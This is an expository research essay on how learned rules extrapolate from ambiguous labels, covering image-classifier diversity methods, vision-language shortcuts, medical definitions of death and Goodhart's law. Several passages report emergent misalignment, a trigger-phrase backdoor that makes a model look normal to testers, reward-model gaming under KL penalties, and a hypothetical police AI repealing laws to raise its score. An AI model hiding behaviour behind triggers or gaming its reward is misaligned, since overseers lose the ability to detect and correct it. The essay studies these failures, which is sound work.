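Benoit and colleagues also show that disagreement alone is not enough to find a good classifier. A network that can represent any rule can label N unlabelled examples in 2^N ways when there are two possible labels, so covering the possibilities could take exponentially many classifiers. They prove that 2N − 1 classifiers (1,999 for a thousand unlabelled examples) can all fit the training data, with no two agreeing on more than half of the unlabelled examples, without any of them beating chance.

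D-BAT and DivDis succeeded with two classifiers, so something else must have steered them towards sensible rules. Benoit and colleagues attribute their success to the learning algorithm, meaning the network's design and its pretraining, the earlier training it had on other data. On the bird pictures and a collection of household objects, replacing the best network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. No network was best on both, and the one that did best on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, did poorly here.

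Adding classifiers didn't make up for a worse network. With its second-best network, D-BAT reached 57.1% on the worst combination of bird and background for every number of classifiers from two to five. DivDis did worse with sixty-four classifiers than with a few.

Another of their experiments shows most directly how the learner chooses among candidates. They divided the ten categories of a standard image collection into two groups of five and used two kinds of network, a simple one called an MLP and a more specialised one called ResNet18. For each network, an automated search in earlier work had found a rule that the network learns especially easily. They kept only the training images on which the true grouping and both easy rules gave the same answer, so the labels fitted three very different rules equally well.

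| Unlabelled images | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The true grouping always contradicts the MLP's easy rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The true grouping always contradicts ResNet18's easy rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT found the true grouping only when the unlabelled images contradicted whatever the network learned first. The labelled images were the same throughout, so they couldn't determine the result. ResNet18 and the MLP extended the labels differently, so a person who looked at only one of them might conclude that its extension was the only natural one.

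In this experiment, the trained networks followed very few candidates, but changing the network changed which ones. This is evidence that a learner's inductive bias makes some candidates less likely to be learned but does not eliminate them. The result also weakens the case that people could list the candidates in advance, because an automated search found the easy rules, which need not match any feature a person would name.

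Armstrong has a more optimistic conjecture about learners that know a lot about the world. In the AXRP interview, he imagined an AI system trained on videos of happy and sad people. The rule that fits best is about the videos themselves, and a system that followed it would fill the universe with videos of happy people. But he argued that a system with a good model of the world could also connect the labels to real people being happy fairly easily, and much more easily than to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, people could rule out the video rule and find that the next candidate was roughly what they meant. He said he strongly believed this but had not proven it.

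Pagliardini and colleagues similarly hope that D-BAT will find a good rule among the few simplest ones, even if it isn't the simplest. None of the experiments on image classifiers tests how many of the simplest rules one would have to consider to include a good one as the number of features grows. A direct test would train many kinds of network on data with ten perfectly correlated binary features, then check each network on all 1,024 combinations of those features. Experimenters could then count how many different rules the networks learned and repeat the test with more features.

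### How one classifier hides the rest

A common way to save labels is to label only the cases the system is least sure of. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows that this fails when the system has already learned a misleading feature. Its example is a simple classifier that draws a line between two groups of points. When two features are strongly correlated, most training points lie along a diagonal and the line comes out tilted. The classifier is then confidently wrong in a large region far from the line. The method never selects points there for labeling, because it selects points near the line, many of which the classifier already gets right.

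Suppose a system has learned to treat a click as a sign of happiness, and is then shown someone who clicks without smiling. A single classifier may be almost certain that the person is happy, which gives the system no reason to ask for a label. Two classifiers, one for clicks and one for smiles, would disagree about the person. The system therefore needs to have found the second classifier before its uncertainty can help it choose the right questions.

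Exceptions in the training data make the problem much easier. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, studied a network fully trained on the ordinary version of the bird pictures, where some waterbirds appear over land. The network fits most pictures with one shared rule about backgrounds and seems to memorise the exceptions one by one. As a result, small changes to an exception reverse the network's answer much more often than small changes to other pictures. Kumar used this to find the exceptions and give them more weight in training, which raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 57.3% to 80.8%. If the correlation in the training data is complete, there are no exceptions to find.

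Looking inside a network doesn't reliably reveal which candidate it has learned either. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read a concept from a network's internal activity. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that such probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only correlate with the concept. To show this, the study compares ordinary probes with probes deliberately trained to detect the wrong features.

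Average test scores can also hide the problem. Networks that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this pattern can result from averaging over many different kinds of unfamiliar example, although many researchers have taken it as a sign that misleading correlations are rare in practice. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the intended candidate.

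### Shortcuts in vision-language models

The image classifiers in these experiments learned from small datasets with a planted correlation. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, learn from enormous and varied data, which should contain many more exceptions to any one correlation. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these models still rely on features that usually go together.

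Researchers started with 55,911 questions from existing tests, of which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, got 11,225 wrong. They used GPT-4o to flag errors that possibly came from a misleading correlation, and people checked these and kept 194. For example, a model might answer that it is raining because someone holds an umbrella, although the sun is shining. For each case, the researchers generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the pictures with the feature.

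All fifteen models tested did worse than random guessing on the original 124 questions. The best scored 37.9%, while guessing would score 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. Scores on the 124 questions were low partly because the set included only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. On the generated pictures, which are simpler, the best model scored 51.5%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

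The collection doesn't show how common such errors are. The 194 confirmed cases make up less than 2% of GPT-4o's errors, but that share depends on which errors GPT-4o flagged as shortcuts and how strictly people checked them.

The more important result for value extrapolation came from further training. Yang and colleagues trained one model on some of the correlations and tested it on others it had not seen. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 45.6% when it trained on the original questions, and to 78.4% when it trained on the generated pictures. The model seems to have learned a general strategy of using the whole scene, so people may not have to correct every misleading correlation separately. But accuracy on ordinary questions dropped by about 14 points, because the same shortcuts had often led to correct answers.

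### Narrow training and broad changes in language models

Text can produce the same ambiguity as pictures. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of 4,038 restaurant reviews in which positive reviews always mention the ambiance and negative ones never do. A language model trained on them learns to predict that a review is positive whenever it mentions the ambiance. The correlation exists only because the experimenters removed the reviews that broke it, 4,279 of which they kept for testing.

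Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can also change behaviour the examples don't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code with security flaws the user wasn't told about. The model then also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects and argued that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of open-ended questions were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful to people. The questions, which *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* also uses, include what the model would do as ruler of the world.

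The training examples fit many candidates. The model could have learned to write flawed code and nothing else, to deceive users about code, or to act maliciously in general. If twenty such behaviours could change independently, there would be about a million possible outcomes, but many such behaviours changed together. The assistant's implied intentions seem to have mattered, because training on flawed code didn't produce the broad change when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

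*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) reports stranger cases. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to behave in other contexts as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or identified him, but the model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

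Ninety yes-or-no facts could combine in more than 10^27 ways, but only a few of those combinations describe a person who often appears in text. The model extended the 90 facts with other traits of the same person. This is the best evidence that a trained system can follow a few common combinations of traits and ignore most others. But those combinations come from correlations in its training text, which do not always match what its trainers want. Teaching the model old bird names, for example, also made it respond as if computers did not exist, which its trainers did not intend.

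Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, studied why the broad change is easier to learn. They trained models on bad medical advice and tried to limit the change to medicine. This worked when they penalised changes to the model's behaviour on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model returned to the broad change. The broad solution fitted the examples well with a smaller change to the model's parameters than the narrow one, and random changes to those parameters harmed it less.

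Training can therefore reach the narrow solution, but ordinary training doesn't. Keeping a change narrow also has a drawback. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods for preventing emergent misalignment and similar failures with only limited data about the desired behaviour, and found a consistent trade-off between learning the new task and keeping the model's good behaviour elsewhere.

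The text used to train a model before fine-tuning also affects which bundle of features it learns easily. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how AI systems behaved in part of that text. With no added text about AI, models chose the misaligned action in 45% of test questions. Adding text about misbehaving AI systems raised this to 51%, while adding text about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9%. The added text included documents matching these questions, so part of the effect may be direct teaching rather than extrapolation. Still, the results suggest that people can influence which candidate a model is likely to learn before they train it on any labelled examples of the value.

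A model can also learn two ways of behaving and show only one. Betley and colleagues trained a version of their model to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise. Someone who tested it without knowing the trigger would have seen only the normal behaviour.

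## Which changes in the world break the correlations?

In most of these experiments, researchers separated the features deliberately, for example by showing digits in random colours. Outside the laboratory, features can separate when the mix of cases changes, when a system moves to a new place, when a technology breaks the link between them, when people describe the world in more detail, or when someone builds an exception on purpose. These changes break different numbers of mechanisms at once, and that number largely determines how fast the combinations multiply.

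As a rough comparison, if k known links break in the earlier tree, where every feature copies its parent, up to 2^(k+1) combinations can occur. If k stays fixed but nobody knows which links will break, the count grows polynomially with the number of features, and if k is a fixed share of the links, it grows exponentially.

| Change | Mechanisms that break together | Growth with the number of features |
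|---|---|---|
| Frequencies only | None | No new combinations, but rare ones can become common |
| New place or population | Often several, perhaps a fixed share | Exponential if the share is fixed, polynomial if the number is |
| New technology | Usually one or two | Polynomial, but each further technology can double the count |
| Finer description | None | Polynomial if the parts rarely separate, exponential if they vary freely |
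| Deliberate construction | As many as the maker chooses | Exponential, or polynomial for a fixed number of alterations |

The middle column is a judgement based on examples, since nobody seems to have counted broken mechanisms across many real changes.

### Changes in frequency

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example in which only frequencies change. A child chooses a starting position, and a light barrier measures the resulting speed. An older child tends to choose higher positions, so high speeds become more common, but speed still depends on position in the same way.

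Such a change can still expose a bad extrapolation. Suppose one person in 10,000 is happy but cannot smile because of facial paralysis. A set of 1,000 labelled encounters has less than a 10% chance of including such a person. If the system then moves to a clinic for facial paralysis, it will meet such people every day, even though the effect of paralysis on smiling has not changed.

The effective count can also rise steeply. For the earlier population of thirty independent features, it rises from about five to about 17,000 if each feature becomes present in 10% of cases instead of 1%. A rise this steep requires many independent causes, because a tree with a single root and no broken links has only two combinations, however common its features become.

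### New places and populations

Moving to another population changes some correlations but not others, as with haplotype blocks in groups with different ancestry. For most other features, researchers assume that few mechanisms change. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which analyses social surveys, uses a prior that gives each mechanism a small expected probability of changing in a new setting. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that mechanisms change independently and that each differs between two settings with a probability below one half.

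Neither assumption sets a fixed limit on the number of broken links. If each link has a 10% chance of changing, a tree of 30 features typically loses three links, which allows 16 combinations, while a tree of 300 loses about thirty, which allows about two billion. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* describes the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis even more loosely, as a change in a strict subset of the mechanisms, which, taken literally, permits all but one to change. A shift can therefore count as "sparse" in this literature while the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of features.

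However, fewer mechanisms may have broken than the number of visible changes suggests. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* distinguishes changes in mechanisms from the changes that researchers observe when some causes are hidden. If two features keep changing between the same pairs of settings, a hidden mechanism may be responsible for both. For example, customers in one country might smile less, chat less and make less eye contact than customers in another because a single custom differs. Someone who treated these as three independent changes would expect eight combinations of the three behaviors, but the custom might produce only two.

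### How medicine separated the signs of death

A new technology often breaks one particular link because people designed it to do that. For example, software that fills in forms automatically would separate the click from satisfaction without affecting smiles. If t technologies each cut a different link in the tree, and people can use any selection of them, up to 2^(t+1) feature combinations become possible. This maximum grows exponentially with the number of technologies, even if the list of features stays the same.

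Death is the best-documented case. For most of history, heartbeat, breathing and brain function stopped within minutes of each other, and decay followed. The brainstem drives breathing, breathing supplies the heart with oxygen, and the heart supplies the brain with blood, so a lasting failure of any one soon stopped the other two.

Mechanical ventilators, which spread through hospitals in the 1950s, broke one link in this loop. A machine could now breathe for a patient whose brainstem had failed, and the heart, which generates its own rhythm, kept beating. In 1959 the French doctors Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described patients in this state and called it *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma. Heart surgery separated the same features in the opposite way, since a patient could now survive a stopped heart. In December 1967, Christiaan Barnard carried out the first human-to-human heart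 transplant, so a heart could now keep beating after its original owner had died.

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. Doctors were to check that the patient did not respond, move, breathe unaided or show reflexes, and to repeat the tests after 24 hours. They also had to rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the diagnosis.

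The committee gave two reasons for a new criterion. Patients with no hope of recovery burdened their families and hospitals, and the old criterion could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. Both reasons concern what people needed the concept of death for. The ventilator had created the new combination, but that didn't determine whether to call it death.

American law eventually accepted both criteria. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law from the early 1980s that most states have adopted in some form, counts a person as dead if either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem, have irreversibly ceased. The brain criterion has caused trouble because some patients who pass the usual tests for brain death still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that regulates hormones. A committee set up to revise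 the law suspended its work in 2023 without reaching agreement.

The current dispute over organ donors concerns the first alternative. In some cases, doctors withdraw life support, wait a few minutes after the heart stops, and declare the patient dead. In a procedure called normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons then block the arteries to the brain and use a pump to restore warm blood flow to the organs. In one version, the heart starts beating again in the donor's chest.

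Critics, including the American College of Physicians in a 2021 statement, object that if surgeons can restore circulation, it had not ceased irreversibly. They also object to blocking the arteries because doing so ensures that the brain does not recover. Defenders reply that the donor is dead because blood will never again reach the brain. The law's drafters and earlier interpreters had little reason to specify whether "circulation" meant blood flow in the brain or in the rest of the body. The procedure separates the two, so the dispute is partly about which one the word referred to.

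### How many definitions of death are there?

People seriously defend four main definitions of death. On the cardiopulmonary definition, death is the loss of circulation and breathing. New Jersey lets people with religious objections to brain death be declared dead on this basis alone. The whole-brain definition is the second alternative in the American model law, and British doctors use a brainstem definition. Some philosophers, including Robert Veatch, have defended a higher-brain definition, on which a person dies when they permanently lose the capacity for consciousness, but no country has adopted it.

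Many more definitions of death are possible. If we consider four functions (circulation, unaided breathing, brainstem function and consciousness), a definition could require the permanent loss of any non-empty subset, which gives 15 possibilities. There are 166 if we allow any rule under which a person with every function is alive, a person with none is dead, and losing another function never changes a person's status from dead to alive.

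But only six of the 16 combinations of these functions can last. When circulation stops, the other three soon fail. A person without a brainstem can neither breathe unaided nor be conscious.

| Functions permanently lost | Cardiopulmonary | Whole-brain or brainstem | Higher-brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alive | Alive | Alive |
| Unaided breathing | Alive | Alive | Alive |
| Consciousness | Alive | Alive | Dead |
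| Consciousness and unaided breathing | Alive | Alive | Dead |
| Those two and brainstem function | Alive | Dead | Dead |
| All four | Dead | Dead | Dead |

Hardly anyone disputes the first two rows or the last. Someone who is conscious but depends on a ventilator is alive. In the three disputed rows, each patient has lost everything the previous one had lost and something more, so a rule only has to set where in this order death begins. That leaves four of the 166 rules, three of which are in the table. The fourth defines death as the loss of both consciousness and unaided breathing. British guidance from 2008 uses almost those words, although doctors establish death by testing the brainstem.

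At this level of detail, causal structure explains why there are so few definitions. It also makes the two alternatives in American law much more alike than they look, because a permanent loss of circulation always leads to the loss of brain function. They differ mainly in the first minutes after the heart stops, when surgeons begin to restore circulation in donors.

Causal structure explains less when we divide the functions further. The whole-brain and brainstem definitions disagree about a patient whose brainstem has failed but who still has some activity elsewhere in the brain. If we listed ten separate brain functions, each of the 1,023 non-empty subsets could serve as a definition, and many of these would disagree about real patients because injuries can destroy some functions and spare others. Nobody defends hundreds of definitions, probably because doctors need bedside tests and lawmakers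 need a line that settles when treatment may stop. In this case, the number of definitions is small because of what people need the concept for and how much detail they can attend to.

The calculation also relies on hindsight, since a doctor in 1900 could not have drawn up the table without foreseeing ventilators. Franklin and colleagues expect that the definition of death would have to change again if doctors learned to heal or reconstruct brains. A loss that is permanent today might then be reversible, and some of the combinations the table excludes might become possible.

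### Finer descriptions

When doctors divide "brain function" into consciousness, reflexes and the regulation of hormones, patients who had looked alike no longer do. The patients differed all along, and no mechanism has broken. Dividing each of 30 features into two raises the number of possible combinations from 2^30 to 2^60, but only from 60 to 120 if at most one link in the tree ever breaks.

A finer description can also make old labels ambiguous. Someone who labelled patients "dead" because their brain function had ceased may not have checked whether the hypothalamus was still working. Once hypothalamic function is treated as a separate feature, it is unclear which of the new combinations those labels cover, so some cases that seemed settled need relabelling.

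Researchers can divide almost anything further, and which divisions are useful depends on the subject. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong notes that nationality is much less well defined than eye colour but far more useful for understanding history, while eye colour is more useful in genetics. A value may likewise need distinctions that a good description of the world would leave out.

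### Altered images of familiar things

People can also create a missing combination directly. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things. They added a fifth leg to dogs and other mammals, a third leg to birds and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They also changed flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and grids with a regular pattern. They then asked vision-language models neutral questions about the 1,392 resulting images, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

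All five models answered every question about unaltered images correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version. The optical illusions raised the average, because those questions were yes-or-no and the models did about as well as guessing. Without the illusions, average accuracy was about 11%, and on animals it was 2.12%.

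The models' image-processing components had encoded the extra legs, since a simple classifier using their output could tell the leg counts apart with 95.26% accuracy. Removing the backgrounds raised the models' accuracy to 38.14%, so familiar backgrounds seem to push the models toward the usual answer. Showing the models examples of five-legged pumas first did not help. People under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the pictures may be hard to judge quickly.

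Newer models do better, but by very different amounts. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports scores on the same test of 21.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 28.0% for GPT-5.2, 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 77.4% for Seed2.0 Pro. These figures come from ByteDance, the developer of Seed2.0 Pro. The test images have been public since 2025, so training on similar pictures could explain part of the improvement.

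*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with easier pictures, used 554 pairs of images that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. People chose the right number from four options for 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. When the models were wrong about an altered image, they gave the usual number 77% of the time, which suggests that their errors came more from prior knowledge about the objects than from miscounting.

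| Model in *CounterCount* | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of any model on ordinary images but was slightly below average on altered ones. Missing parts were harder to notice than added ones. After the researchers removed a part, models gave the usual number about two thirds of the time, compared with 22% to 36% after they added one.

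The models did not use step-by-step reasoning in the main comparison, so the results may understate what they can do in normal use. But turning reasoning on for four of the models raised their accuracy on altered images by only about four points. Warning the models that some images had unrealistic counts helped by a similar amount.

These tests break one link at a time, so the number of altered cases grows only in proportion to the number of features. The models still fail, but this is a different problem from having too many candidates. A model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog hasn't detected the new combination, so it has no basis for flagging the case for people to label. Strong correlations in the training data can therefore hide the cases in which candidates disagree. The tests involve legs, ears and stripes, and features that matter to values might be easier or harder to perceive.

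### Filling in the gaps between kinds

Armstrong's essay *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* considers what would happen if someone created new kinds of thing on a large scale. It starts from Yudkowsky's picture of categories as clusters in "thingspace", with penguins at the edge of the "bird" cluster. Armstrong imagines genetic engineers creating "panguens", animals that live in the cold, waddle on land and swim well. Most are mammals, but they can all interbreed with penguins. The most natural category for a penguin would then be "panguen", even though penguins had not changed.

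He then tries to turn Abraham Lincoln into a bird. Hybrids between birds and humans would connect those two clusters, but Lincoln would still resemble other mammals. So the engineers also create hybrids between lizards and every mammal except humans. All other mammals then share the feature "has a lizard hybrid", which pushes humans further from the other mammals because they lack it.

Joining two clusters takes few new kinds. If two animals differ in 20 binary features, there are 1,048,574 possible mixtures of the two, but a chain that changes one feature at a time needs only 19 of them. Blurring the line between two categories therefore doesn't require an exponential number of combinations, although writing a definition that works for every possible mixture still requires considering all of them.

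Armstrong concludes that common definitions are good at telling apart things that exist, but bad at telling apart things that could exist. "Featherless biped" picks out humans almost perfectly today, but only because nobody has built other featherless bipeds. He suggests starting from the set of actual humans and extending it as people would, with caution wherever the defining features no longer occur together.

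A commenter proposed defining categories by descent. Penguins are birds because their ancestors were birds, which nobody can change. On this view, panguens are hybrids of penguins and mammals, and penguins remain birds however many panguens exist. Existing animals would then keep their categories, but new ones can have any mixture of ancestors.

Another commenter objected that descent doesn't help with a goal such as increasing the number of happy humans, because tiny smiling faces modelled on people would also owe their form to humans. Descent works for birds because we know that evolution produced them, and we can specify that process without leaving room for an AI system to interfere. We have no comparable account of which future processes would produce real happiness.

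### When separated features come back together

More knowledge doesn't always produce more candidates. In Armstrong's police example, the rewards for happiness and law enforcement converge again under a broader concept, "people approve of this".

A broader concept leaves the number of combinations unchanged, but it labels the ones that nobody has labelled. It also has more evidence behind it than either reward alone, because it has to fit the labels for both. This rules out concepts that fit the happiness labels but not the labels about the law. Several broader concepts may still fit all the labels. "People approve of this" and "people would approve of this if they knew all the facts" agree in most ordinary cases but disagree when someone is happy because of a lie.

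The criteria for death may be reconverging in a similar way. A 2023 Canadian clinical guideline defines death as the permanent cessation of brain function, whether caused by a brain injury or by loss of circulation to the brain. Under this definition, the two criteria in American law are two ways of detecting the same condition, and organ donors are dead as long as blood cannot return to the brain.

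People who think that a body with a beating heart is alive will not accept this definition, and further medical facts are unlikely to persuade them. Reconvergence here means reducing two criteria to one by favouring one side of the dispute. That may be the right choice, but it is a judgement about what matters in death. Franklin and colleagues note that much of parliaments' legal work is clarifying concepts in this way when new situations arise.

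## Does an optimising AI break the correlations itself?

An AI system can break the correlation between features through its own actions, even if nothing else in the world changes. Armstrong briefly raises this possibility in *Reward splintering for AI design*. In his example, a police AI is rewarded for enforcing the law. During training, the law is fixed or changes for reasons unrelated to the AI, so the AI can affect only how well it is enforced. A much more powerful system could also influence what the law says. It could then raise its score without any police work by repealing every law that people often break. Armstrong suggests extra caution wherever a feature starts to depend on the AI's own choices.

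An optimising AI can break the correlations by selection or by intervention. Selection means picking extreme cases from those that already occur, as when an employer hires the applicants with the best test scores. Intervention means setting a feature directly, so that it no longer depends on its usual causes, as when an applicant buys the answers to the test. Correlation in the original data gives some protection against selection, but much less against intervention.

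### Picking extreme cases

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Suppose a system optimises a proxy for the true value, and both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. A case whose proxy score is t standard deviations above average then has a value of 0.9t on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The best proxy score among a million cases is about 4.9, so that case has an expected value of about 4.4. The highest value in the million is also about 4.9, but it usually belongs to another case. The case chosen by the proxy therefore falls short of the highest value by about half a standard deviation on average, but harder selection still raises the expected value.

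David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which summarises their four mechanisms, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It describes this form as the easiest to deal with, because a selector who knows the correlation can correct for it. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches cases so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds.

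Even in the harmless case, selecting for high proxy scores weakens the correlation. In the example, it falls from 0.9 in the whole population to 0.48 among cases with a proxy score above three standard deviations, and to 0.35 above five. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that for normal distributions this correlation tends to zero as the threshold rises, even if the proxy's error depends on the value. But the value keeps rising without limit if it varies more than the error does, which they call "benign" Goodhart.

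Selection can also find unusual combinations of binary features, if they aren't too rare. In the earlier population of 30 features that copy a hidden bit with 5% errors, about one person in 177 smiles and shows none of the other 29 features, so a system that looks for such people will soon find one. A particular combination with 15 features present and 15 absent occurs in about one person in 10^20, so no realistic search would find it.

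### When large errors are common

Selection works much less well if large errors are common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, where the proxy score is the sum of the true value and an error. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger.

Their result for selection requires four conditions:

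- The value has a finite average.
- The error is independent of the value.
- The error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, so that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost always responsible.
- Extreme errors are much more common than equally extreme values.

If almost every extreme score comes from an extreme error, the average value of the selected cases returns to the average of the whole population as the required score rises. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and the value has no upper limit, the average value instead grows without limit.

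Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. It first trains a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then trains the language model to get high scores from it. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

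D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q is the original distribution of answers and P is the new one.

With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty can fail. Suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so the original model produces an error above a million once in 10^18 answers. If a new model produces one once in 100,000 answers and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 15, but its divergence from the original is only about 0.0004 bits. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 162 bits. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, some models get an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. If the true value is light-tailed, such models are hardly better than the original. But training may not find one, and Kwa and colleagues think it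 more likely that the divergence will grow as well.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two openly available reward models, partly by scoring tens of thousands of sequences. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising a reward model too hard makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors and value depend on each other.

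An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how much it matters whether the proxy's error is independent of the value. The value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact except when the value lies between -1 and 1, where it has a bell-curve error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The error therefore averages zero at every level of value, yet nearly all very high scores come from cases in this middle range with a large positive error. As the score rises, the average value of the selected cases approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because those cases gather at the top edge of the middle range. Their point still holds, since the average value stops rising however high the score.

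Dependence can also worsen the effects of heavy tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong law in which the largest errors tend to occur when the value is low. In one version, the average value is 1 in the whole population but only about 0.0025 among cases with a score above 20.

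### Happiness and morality at the extremes

Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) applies the idea of selection to concepts. In surveys of happiness, Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they report positive emotions, and African countries when they say how meaningful their lives are. Alexander imagines two people who learned the word "happy" from the same clear cases, such as a contented millionaire and a prisoner in pain. They might agree on 99.9% of questions without noticing that their concepts differ slightly, and then disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

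He thinks moral systems behave similarly. Utilitarian, religious and rule-based moralities all approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor, but their ideal worlds have little in common. By the end of the essay, he doubts that tails are the right metaphor, because the person with the strongest grip still has strong arms, while a religious believer would find a universe converted into ecstatic nerve tissue abominable. He prefers to compare moral systems to lines on a transit map that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the region.

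The difference between selection and intervention explains his doubt. Comparing Finland with Costa Rica means selecting among existing countries, where the causes of happiness still connect its features. Someone would have to build a universe of ecstatic nerve tissue, and the builder could leave out every feature that a moral system doesn't require.

### Setting features directly

Manheim and Garrabrant put this in a separate category, causal Goodhart. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that the proxy is related to the goal but doesn't cause it, so changing the proxy may not affect the goal. For example, software that automatically clicks "satisfied" doesn't make anyone happier.

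How many different worlds could result if an AI can set every feature? The following argument derives the number from a simple model, not from a published source. Suppose an AI can set each of n features separately, each feature costs something to produce, and the AI follows a candidate that requires every feature in some subset S. A situation that meets the requirement is worth b, and b is larger than the total cost of the features in S. The AI maximises

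(b if every feature in S is present, otherwise 0) − (total cost of the features present).

An AI optimising for a candidate that requires the features in S does best by producing exactly those features. Leaving one out would lose b and save less than b, and adding a feature outside S would only lower the total. Each of the 2^n − 1 required-subset candidates therefore has a different best world. The probabilities of the combinations don't appear in the calculation, so the result is the same however strongly the features were correlated before.

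If the features are a smile, the words "I am happy" and a click, an AI that follows the candidate "good means a smile" creates a world where people smile, say nothing and never click. An AI that follows the candidate requiring a smile and a click creates a world where people do both but say nothing. These two candidates disagreed about only 5% of people in the population of noisy copies, but if the AI follows the first one, they disagree about every person whose features it sets.

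Most pairs of candidates conflict in this way. A world that is best under one candidate is good under another only if it includes every feature the other requires. With 30 features and two candidates chosen at random, the chance of this is about 1 in 5,600. A world with every feature is good under all the candidates, but an AI that follows only one candidate has no reason to spend resources on features that candidate doesn't require.

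The any-rule count changes too. Under an arbitrary rule, the best world is the easiest combination to produce among those that count as good. With ten features, the 2^1022 candidates have at most 1,023 different best worlds between them. If no two combinations are equally easy to produce, half of the candidates have the same best world, which contains only the easiest feature to produce. An AI with a strange rule would most likely produce one or two of the easiest signs of happiness and nothing else.

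*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) is the closest published precedent, and it studies graded features. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world, but a robot's goal includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, such as time or money. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could reduce one a little further and use the freed resource to increase an attribute in its goal.

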